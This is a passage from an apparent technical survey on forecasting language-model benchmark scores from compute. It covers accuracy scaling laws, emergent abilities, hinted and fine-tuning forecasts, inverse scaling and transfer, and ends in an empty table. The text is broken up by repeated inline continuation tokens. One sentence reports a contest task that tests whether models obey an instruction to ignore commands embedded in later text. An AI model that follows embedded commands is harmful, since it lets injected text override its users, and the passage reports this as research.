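Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs has a corrected accuracy of 0.30, and one trained with 10²¹ has 0.45. The negative natural logarithms of these accuracies are 1.204 and 0.799, so ten times the compute multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.663. Another tenfold increase would reduce it to 0.530, which corresponds to a corrected accuracy of about 0.59 at 10²² FLOPs. On a four-choice test, the raw score would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.59, or 69 per cent.

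A straight line through the two measured scores would predict nearly the same result, 70 per cent. The choice of formula matters more at higher compute. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the power law predicts 84 per cent and the straight line predicts 92.5 per cent. With enough compute, the straight line predicts scores above 100 per cent.

Krajewski and colleagues carried out 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For their main test, they used 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the formula to runs with at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They compared this formula with a more flexible one, in which the curve can bend once. The errors are in percentage points.

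| Benchmark | What it tests | Two-constant law | Formula with a bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science questions | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| WinoGrande | Resolving pronouns | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| LBPP | Programming | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| WebQS | Factual questions | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier science questions | 1.9 | 5.6 |
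| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday events | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Average | | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Each formula did better on six of the twelve tests, so the reasons to prefer the two-constant law are that it is simpler and its worst errors were smaller. An error that is small in points can also be large relative to the score, as on LBPP, where an error of 1.5 points was 13 per cent of the true score.

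They extended the law to models trained on more or less data for their size by replacing its right-hand side with the Chinchilla formula's model-size and data terms, A/N^α + B/D^β. The average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points. They also extended the law to pass@k, the share of programming problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The negative logarithm of pass@k fell as a power of k, and fell faster for models with more training compute. The average error of pass@k forecasts on held-out data was 2.8 points.

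Under the formula, a model trained with enough compute would get a perfect score, which is impossible if some answers in the test's key are wrong or ambiguous. Krajewski and colleagues give a version with a lower maximum score for such tests. They also warn that later training, such as instruction tuning, can change the scores.

### Is the direct method better?

Krajewski and colleagues found that their two-constant law was much more accurate than a two-step method, which predicts the loss and then converts it into accuracy. The average error was 1.5 points for their law and 4.4 to 4.7 points for two versions of the two-step method. These averages match the results for five multiple-choice tests, not all twelve benchmarks. The researchers attribute the gap to errors in the predicted loss, which grow in the conversion to accuracy.

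Bhagia and colleagues had concluded the opposite. When they merged their two steps into one formula, errors rose on four of the eight tests, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted formula no longer depended on model size.

The designs of the studies probably explain much of this. Bhagia and colleagues had to fit the seven constants in their merged formula to the final scores of only 16 models. With two steps, they could use about 1,400 checkpoints to learn how loss relates to accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to runs that all had the same ratio of data to parameters, which is a much easier problem.

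The two studies also extrapolated over different distances. The OLMo 2 targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model, while Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of 6.7 at most. Even so, their two-step forecasts missed by slightly more than Bhagia and colleagues' did, which suggests that their use of the two-step method could have been better. The direct law looks like the better choice for a short extrapolation with many similar runs, but nobody has shown that it would also be more accurate over a factor of 200.

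### Why wrong answers matter

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why multiple-choice accuracy is harder to predict than loss. Accuracy depends on whether the correct answer has a higher probability than a few particular wrong ones, while loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer.

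On a question with four options, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the wrong ones 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, so it answers correctly. A larger model might give the right answer 0.05 and the wrong ones 0.07, 0.01 and 0.01. The probability of the right answer has more than doubled, but the larger model gets the question wrong because it gives one of the wrong answers a higher probability.

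Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely five model families' results on each question tracked compute. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. When they divided the probability of the right answer by the total for all the available options, only about 40 per cent of questions had a correlation that high. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, did not restore it, so replacing accuracy with a smoother measure is not enough.

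Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well. Bhagia and colleagues tried a similar approach, with a loss that takes all the options into account. When they knew its true value, this loss predicted accuracy better than task loss did, but it was harder to forecast precisely enough to be useful. On PIQA, which has two options per question, it was 0.69 for a model that guessed and 0.65 for one that scored 83 per cent, so tiny errors in the loss became large errors in the score. On MMLU, the overall error rose from less than 1 point to between 9 and 10.

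Schaeffer and colleagues' finding is about single questions, but a benchmark score averages over hundreds or thousands of them. If scaling up a model turns some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, more or less at random, the changes partly cancel and the score can still follow a smooth curve. This is probably why Krajewski and colleagues could predict ARC Challenge to within a point. Averaging does not help if a group of questions shares the same tempting wrong answer.

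### Most tasks did not scale smoothly

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had chosen their 17. They plotted scores against loss and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 per cent). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, varied too much to reveal one, or rose abruptly.

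They also found that the choice of validation text, the text used to measure loss, can change which training data looks better. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, a broader collection. When loss was measured on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve relating loss to performance on HellaSwag. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models appeared to do much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with one validation text and the C4 models with the other.

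Both comparisons used the same HellaSwag and CoQA scores and differed only in the loss used to match the models. A model trained on C4 has seen little code, so to match a RedPajama model's loss on code, it probably has to be larger or train for longer. Either would also make it better at other things. Comparing the models at equal compute would avoid this problem.

The result shows that loss is a good stand-in for ability only among models trained on the same data. Gadre and colleagues limited their claim to such models. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that the training data determines how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another. A laboratory that changes its training data therefore can't assume that its old conversion from loss to accuracy still holds.

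Finally, Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of DataDecide, another large set of training runs. Of the ten tasks both projects used, scores followed different patterns on three. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' models but improved smoothly in DataDecide's. Gadre and colleagues had set up the test differently and offered fewer answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre and colleagues' models but not in DataDecide's, which covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

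### How far do the studies conflict?

The researchers asked different questions, so their findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Gadre and colleagues predicted an average over tasks that small models could already do to some extent. Lourie, Hu and Cho asked how many individual tasks show predictable improvement when nobody has screened them, and their 46 tasks included many unusual ones from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks by outside contributors. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks and excluded from each fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance.

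The studies also judged predictability by different standards. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a task as predictable if its scores formed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They classed an S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate from the flat part. Bhagia et al. and Krajewski et al. used S-shaped formulas, so they might have predicted a few of the 28 failures, provided some of their small models had already left the flat part.

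Training data also matters. Krajewski and colleagues trained their main models on plenty of code and mathematics, and the models' programming scores followed the law. When they trained similar models on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, while scores on eight other tests still scaled smoothly. Gadre and colleagues also used mostly small models, with fewer than half a billion parameters. They tuned their settings at 20 tokens per parameter, then reused them at other ratios. Poor tuning of small models can hide a scaling law for loss, and could presumably hide one for accuracy too.

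Some studies have predicted HellaSwag scores much better than others. Gadre and colleagues' forecasts of the error rate were off by 26 to 82 per cent. Krajewski and colleagues missed the accuracy by 3 points, and Bhagia and colleagues by 1 to 2 points over a much longer extrapolation. All three used the same test, so the poor forecasts must have come from the models, the formula or the number of data points.

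Lourie, Hu and Cho's practical advice therefore still holds. A developer can forecast scores on many standard tests to within a few points, but has to check that the trend exists for each test and each training setup. The successful forecasts are mostly for tests that researchers already knew to be predictable, so they give little evidence about how predictable scores on an unfamiliar test will be.

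### Forecasts without new training runs

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models at increasing scales. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used about 100 models that others had already released. But these models come from different families, which turn compute into ability at different rates, so one curve relating compute to scores will not fit them all.

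Their solution was to describe each model by its results on standard tests. They collected scores for 77 base models on eight benchmarks and used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. A single combination, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and three accounted for about 97 per cent. The method then uses two relationships:

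ability = θ × log(compute) + ν

transformed score on a harder task = β × ability + α

The constants θ and ν differ between families, while β and α are the same for all. The transformation turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. Within each family, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. A tenfold increase in compute raised it by 0.52 in Llama 2 and 0.17 in Pythia.

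Ruan and colleagues report that they could predict GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks from its scores on simpler tests, using a relationship fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also predicted how much large models gain from writing out their reasoning, and found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models were enough to make these predictions. Their method can estimate an existing model's result on a new and expensive benchmark without running it. Predicting the result of a model that does not exist yet would also require a forecast of its general ability, which depends on how efficiently its family uses compute.

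Without such an adjustment, a formula fitted to one model family can make poor predictions for another. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) used 12 versions of two Llama 2 models to fit a formula that predicts scores from compute and prompt length. For a larger Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, the predictions were within about 3 points of the actual scores on arithmetic, common sense and translation. But Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model scored 26 points higher than predicted on common sense.

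Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used a small neural network rather than a formula to forecast benchmark scores. They trained it on scores for 66 tasks from 144 public training runs, which covered six model sizes and 24 training datasets. The network receives a model's scores from the first 20 per cent of a training run, along with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual pieces of text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

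The network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped formula fitted to each task, even though Hu and colleagues gave the formula the true later loss. A version of the network that received only the average probability did worse, which suggests that averaging the loss discards useful information. The network was trained on data from models with at most a billion parameters, but it also beat the formulas on models with up to 12 billion and on one that was not a pure transformer.

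An error of 2 points is less impressive on tests where scores hardly change. Most of the 66 tasks seem to be individual MMLU subjects, on which such small models improve little. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the earlier runs gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-shaped formula and 2.0 for the network. On HellaSwag, the network's error was 0.5 points and the formula's was 4.0. The network also picked the better of two training setups 77 per cent of the time. Because it needs the first fifth of a run, it can't help a developer decide whether to start training a model, but it can help them decide whether to stop.

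## Why do some abilities seem to appear suddenly?

Forecasts of benchmark scores work best when small models already beat chance. On some tests, every small model scores at chance and a larger one does well, so the small models' scores show no trend to extrapolate. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps happen in the models or come from the way people test them. The scoring rule probably explains many jumps on tests that require a long, exact answer. It does not explain the jumps on multiple-choice exams, where much of the improvement comes from models learning the question format.

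### The original claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating from the smaller models. They looked for scores that stay near chance as compute grows and then rise well above it. They plotted eight such tasks, on which models were given at most a few solved examples. They also listed techniques, such as writing out the reasoning, that help only models above a certain size. The table gives the scale at which some of these abilities appeared.

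| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Mathematics word problems, with written reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
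| MMLU (exam questions) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that tempt models into false answers) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Results on the Word in Context benchmark had already misled experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one solved example. OpenAI suggested that left-to-right prediction might be the cause and proposed training a model of similar size that used context from both sides, as BERT does. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM later beat chance with ordinary left-to-right prediction, though the 62-billion-parameter version did not.

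The evidence that abilities appeared suddenly was weaker than the charts suggested, because each model family had only a few sizes. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. A steady improvement across that 30- to 50-fold gap would look the same as a jump.

Wei and colleagues also warned that better data can lower the scale at which an ability appears. On six emergent tasks from BIG-bench, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores were flat. They thought this improvement neither explained the jumps nor showed when one would come.

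### Does the scoring rule create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that in many cases it does. Suppose the loss falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of getting one token right is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too. But if a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, and errors on different tokens are independent, then:

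accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

The model improves at every step, but someone who counts only perfect answers sees almost no improvement until late. A small test makes the improvement even harder to see. With 100 questions, a model that has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting each one right has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero.

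If this explanation is correct, the ability is predictable. Taking logarithms gives −log(accuracy) = L × loss, so if the loss follows a power law, the negative logarithm of accuracy does too. Krajewski and colleagues later used this form for their forecasts. A forecaster would only need enough test questions to measure the small models' tiny scores.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest model. When they counted how many tokens had to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model beat chance. Accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts, although the formula's independence assumption is false.

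Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at published results on BIG-bench. More than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This is limited evidence, because the share would also be high if most of the tasks used those rules. Rescoring the same tasks was a better test. When they replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score, which uses squared errors, several of the jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared. They also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

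They claim that some of the reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities. A smoother measure also may not reflect what a user cares about, since a program with 95 per cent of its tokens right may not run.

### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints from throughout training on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

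Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the beginning. On the other four, all three models scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

Du and colleagues checked whether this threshold came from the scoring rule. On MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, for which lower is better, started improving earlier, but a model can improve it a great deal just by becoming less confident in its guesses. A model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent always scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. None of the models did better than 0.75 before the threshold, so the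 earlier improvement may not support Schaeffer and colleagues. Less confident guessing may also explain some of the smooth curves for LaMDA.

This is good evidence against the metric explanation for multiple-choice exams. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, because Du and colleagues reported only exact-match scores for it. A word problem takes several steps, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong, so the formula p^L may still explain much of that threshold.

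Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with a higher pretraining loss and present in models with a lower one. With a fixed amount of training data, the loss depends on the number of parameters N as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the floor and N₀ and α are constants. An ability that appears below a loss of η therefore appears above this size:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

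A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with a threshold. Once η is known, a loss forecast can show which planned models will pass it. But Du and colleagues found η by training models that passed it, and their value of 2.2 does not carry over to models with a different vocabulary or training text. Their performance curves also bend at the threshold and then climb gradually. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that emergent abilities are hard to foresee than that they arrive all at once.

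### Knowing the answer and choosing the letter

Much of the jump on MMLU comes from the question format, which usually requires the model to answer with a letter. Bhagia and colleagues instead scored the text of each answer, which is known as the cloze format.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, using both cloze and lettered questions. MMLU accuracy rose much more smoothly with compute in the cloze format. In the lettered format, the sharp improvement remained even when the researchers used the Brier score instead of accuracy. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use the cloze format, also showed emergence when the researchers rewrote them as lettered questions.

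This would explain why Bhagia and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model began to improve on every lettered test at once. It is much more likely that the model learned to match an answer to its letter than that it suddenly acquired knowledge of so many subjects. Wei, Tay and colleagues had suggested that answering knowledge questions across many subjects might require a model above some threshold size. The cloze results suggest that smaller models had some of this knowledge but could not show it on lettered tests.

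Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a jump can depend on how researchers test a model. But for multiple-choice exams, changing the scoring rule alone does not remove the jump.

### Runs that differ only by chance

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. In one experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. With the same data and settings, performance improved smoothly with size for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others.

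Suppose a failed run scores 5 per cent and a successful one 95 per cent. If the share of successful runs rises from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent as models grow, the average score rises from 14 to 32, 50, 68 and 86 per cent. The average climbs steadily, although no run scores near 50. Someone who trains one model at each size will probably see a jump, and may see the score rise, fall and rise again.

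Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, which changes continuously, and still found the two groups. A harsh scoring rule therefore does not cause the split.

The researchers could not afford to pretrain large models 80 times, so they took two Qwen2.5 models, replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When these questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most of the 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero on MMLU. At 10 per cent, the runs split into one group near zero, which had not learned the format, and another at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, every run reached about chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level at 10 per cent. The loss on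 the MMLU answers split in the same way, while the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster.

The choice of metric alone cannot easily explain this, since individual runs really do differ. But the result also weakens the idea that an ability appears at a fixed size. The share of successful additions mostly grew gradually, while the most common score jumped. There was one abrupt change at a smaller size than that jump. No run could succeed until the addition models had at least three layers, or two attention heads per layer in the experiments that varied width.

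Even if the average over many training runs is predictable, it may be a poor guide to the one large run a developer can afford. It is uncertain how much this matters for frontier models, because resetting two parts of a finished model is a much milder test than pretraining from scratch, and nobody has repeated a frontier training run dozens of times.

### Fine-tuning as a measuring instrument

If small models fail because they do not know the task format, a little practice with it should reveal what they can do. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions from multiple-choice benchmarks other than MMLU, then tested them on MMLU. The table shows the results for models trained before November 2023. After that, developers more often included such practice material in pretraining.

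| Practice questions | Compute at which scores leave chance level (FLOPs) | Variation explained by a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

The straight line relates accuracy to the logarithm of pretraining compute. After training on 64,000 practice questions, models began to score above chance at about a twenty-third of the compute originally needed, and the line accounted for nearly all the differences in accuracy between them. This new threshold was roughly the scale of a 410-million-parameter model, so few models fell below it. The pattern was similar on GSM8K after practice on other mathematics problems.

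Practice also explained most of the apparent advantage of newer models. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After all the models received the same fine-tuning, both gaps shrank to about half a point. A jump in scores between an old model and a new one can therefore come from a change in training data rather than scale.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this shift into a forecasting method. They wanted to know when a model would first beat chance with only a few examples in its prompt, using nothing but models that still failed. Their procedure had four steps:

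1. They took checkpoints from the training of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and fine-tuned copies of each on different amounts of task data.
2. For each amount of data, they described accuracy as flat down to some pretraining loss E, and rising in a straight line below it: accuracy = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B.
3. They described how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, D, as E = k × (log D)^α + C. In practice, they fitted this formula and the one above together.
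4. They extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The value of E at that point is the forecast.

More fine-tuning data let weaker models succeed, so E moved to a higher loss. Following the curve toward less data shows how much better a model must be to succeed without the extra data. The researchers checked their forecasts against checkpoints with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

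They predicted the emergence point to within 0.1 nats of loss on all four tests they tried: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, the test of judging grammar. They then removed the strongest small checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked. On MMLU, it worked with models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past the emergence point. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

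This is progress on a problem where ordinary extrapolation has no trend to follow, but the forecasts don't extend far. By comparison, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on programming problems from models with a thousandth of its compute, though only for problems that small models sometimes solved. The tolerance of 0.1 nats is also generous. In a separate forecast for APPS, a hard programming benchmark, Snell and colleagues estimated that Llama 2 would need a loss 0.15 nats lower than its 70-billion-parameter version had. They converted this to about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the estimate because Meta had released no Llama 2 model of that size.

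The method may be more useful for choosing training data. Snell and colleagues correctly predicted from the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints that a second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, would start scoring above chance on MMLU before the first version did.

The researchers do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might bring out an ability that the model already has, or it might speed up the learning of a new one. They also doubt that the method would work as well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents.

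### Hints instead of fine-tuning

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) extended the reach of these forecasts considerably by making the test easier instead of training the model for it. One method puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. Another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. A third mixes the model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger teacher model that has the solution in its prompt.

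Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints grew, even for models that scored near zero without them. A larger hint had much the same effect as a larger model, so one formula could cover both:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. F is the floor for small models, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test. Snell and colleagues' method follows the same logic but uses fine-tuning data instead of hints.

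The best results came from Delphi, a series of models that share one training recipe. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the teacher method to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs and predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs to within 3 points of the true 25.9 per cent. Fitting an ordinary curve to the same small models without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs barely improved it. Across several model families and three benchmarks, including AIME, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

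A thousandfold extrapolation from models scoring near zero would have seemed infeasible two years earlier. But the comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because an ordinary curve fitted to scores near zero can predict almost any result. In one case it predicted nearly 100 per cent for a model that scored 12 per cent. The researchers also excluded families in which every model scored zero from their main results, so most of the evidence concerns abilities that did eventually appear.

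Weak models cannot always use the help they are given. Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12 per cent even when they were shown the whole worked solution except the final answer. The teacher method avoids this problem but needs a strong model with the same vocabulary. Random variation between training runs can also make forecasts less accurate. The mean error of the Delphi forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when van Adrichem and colleagues used a single training run for most of the compute budgets instead of averaging three. Above all, the method needs a benchmark with known solutions, so it cannot reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test.

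### When scores fall before they rise

On some tasks, larger models do worse than small ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find examples, which awarded prizes to 11 of 99 entries. Most of the winning tasks were easy for people.

There are four suggested reasons why a larger model may do worse than a smaller one on some tasks. It may rely on what it memorized in training instead of following the prompt. For example, when asked to copy a sentence that contains a spelling mistake, it corrects the mistake more often than a smaller model does. It may also imitate faulty reasoning in its training text, do an easier task that resembles the real one, or draw the wrong lesson from correct examples.

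Hindsight Neglect, one of the winning tasks, illustrates the last cause. The model has to judge whether a person was right to take a bet, given the odds. In the solved examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The test question breaks this pattern. For example, a person takes a bet with a 90 per cent chance of winning $50 and a 10 per cent chance of losing $5, and loses. The bet was worth $44.50 on average, so taking it was right. A model that has learned from the examples to look only at the outcome will answer that it was wrong, and so will do worse than a very small model that has not learned the pattern and guesses.

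These declines often reversed with more scale. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. On six tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, scores fell and then rose. On one they rose throughout, and on the other four they kept falling. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one that resembles it, medium-sized models do the easier one, and large models can ignore it and do the real one. Adding one solved example to the prompt stopped or reversed the decline on the four tasks where scores had kept falling. Even where scores recovered, PaLM's largest version was often no better than its smallest.

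OpenAI then reported that GPT-4 had reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect, where its earlier models had done worse as they grew. Anyone extrapolating from those models would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse. Outsiders don't know GPT-4's size or training data, so they cannot tell how much of the reversal came from scale. On another task, GPT-4 still corrected a spelling mistake that it was supposed to copy.

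Average accuracy can fall without the ability itself getting worse. In a counting experiment by Zhao and colleagues, average accuracy fell over some range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs did not get worse.

Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse. McKenzie and colleagues found this pattern in one of the contest's tasks, which tested whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore any commands in the text that follows. Tests on the smaller models would therefore have been falsely reassuring.

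## How predictable is the result of fine-tuning?

Supervised fine-tuning gives fairly predictable results when one model learns one task from plenty of examples. Forecasts are much less reliable when the dataset is small, or when a developer has to choose between base models without fine-tuning them first. A base model with a lower pretraining loss usually makes a better fine-tuned model, but there are many exceptions.

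### How much data is pretraining worth?

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured the benefit of pretraining in units of data. The OpenAI team trained transformers of many sizes to predict Python code, starting some from random weights and others from weights pretrained on English text.

Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on 1 million characters of Python, and a model of the same size trained from scratch needs 601 million characters to match it. Pretraining was then worth 600 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues call this quantity the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it follows a power law:

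D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters in the fine-tuning set and N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. For the move from English text to Python, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with a billion parameters fine-tuned on a million characters of Python, D_F^0.18 is about 12 and N^0.38 is about 2,630. Multiplying these by 19,000 gives a D_T of about 600 million characters, so pretraining makes the dataset worth about 600 times its size. With ten times as much Python, D_T rises only to about 900 million, and the multiplier falls to about 90. Making the model ten times larger would raise D_T by a factor of 2.4, which is slightly more than the effect of using a hundred times as much fine-tuning data.

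The formula is approximate. In one example from the paper, a model with 40 million parameters learned from 300,000 characters of Python, and pretraining was worth about 1,000 times that amount of data, while the formula gives 475 times.

Pretraining helps more when its text resembles the task. When half the pretraining text was code in other programming languages, α fell to 0.096 and k rose to 210,000. For the billion-parameter model above, this gives a D_T of about 2.1 billion characters, three and a half times the value for pretraining on English alone.

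The formula applies only when task data is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python each model would need to get within about 1 per cent of the loss it could reach with unlimited data. The formula fitted well when models had less than a tenth of that amount. With plentiful data, pretraining could make models worse. Models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Small pretrained models never caught up with those trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times as much data as they should have needed.

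Pretraining on English can make a small network worse at Python when there is enough Python to train on, an effect "Scaling Laws for Transfer" calls ossification. Pretraining helps mainly by making up for missing task data, which is no longer needed with that much Python. The network still starts from weights suited to English, and a small one may have trouble moving away from them. But the researchers did little to tune the fine-tuning settings, so better settings might remove the effect, and they warn that large models may behave differently.

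### When the pretraining loss misleads

Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape hardly affects its pretraining loss, but Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Scale Efficiently*, found that shape matters a good deal after fine-tuning. At Google, they pretrained more than 200 versions of T5, with between 5 million and 30 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on language-understanding tasks. Pretraining loss depended mainly on size, as expected, but size was only weakly related to scores on the SuperGLUE benchmark after fine-tuning.

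In one comparison, a very wide model with 12 layers had better perplexity but scored 76.5 on SuperGLUE, while a narrower one with 32 layers scored 79.9. Tay and colleagues matched the standard 220-million-parameter T5 with deeper, narrower models that had half the parameters. They accept that a lower loss still goes with better results over a wide enough range of sizes, but they object that developers usually choose between models of similar size, where the one with the lower loss can perform worse.

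Differences in shape are only one cause. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared models with almost identical loss. They generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and pretrained each model until its loss was close to that minimum. Then they froze each model and trained a small classifier on its internal representations to identify hidden grammatical categories in the sentences.

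| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A accuracy (%) | Task B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
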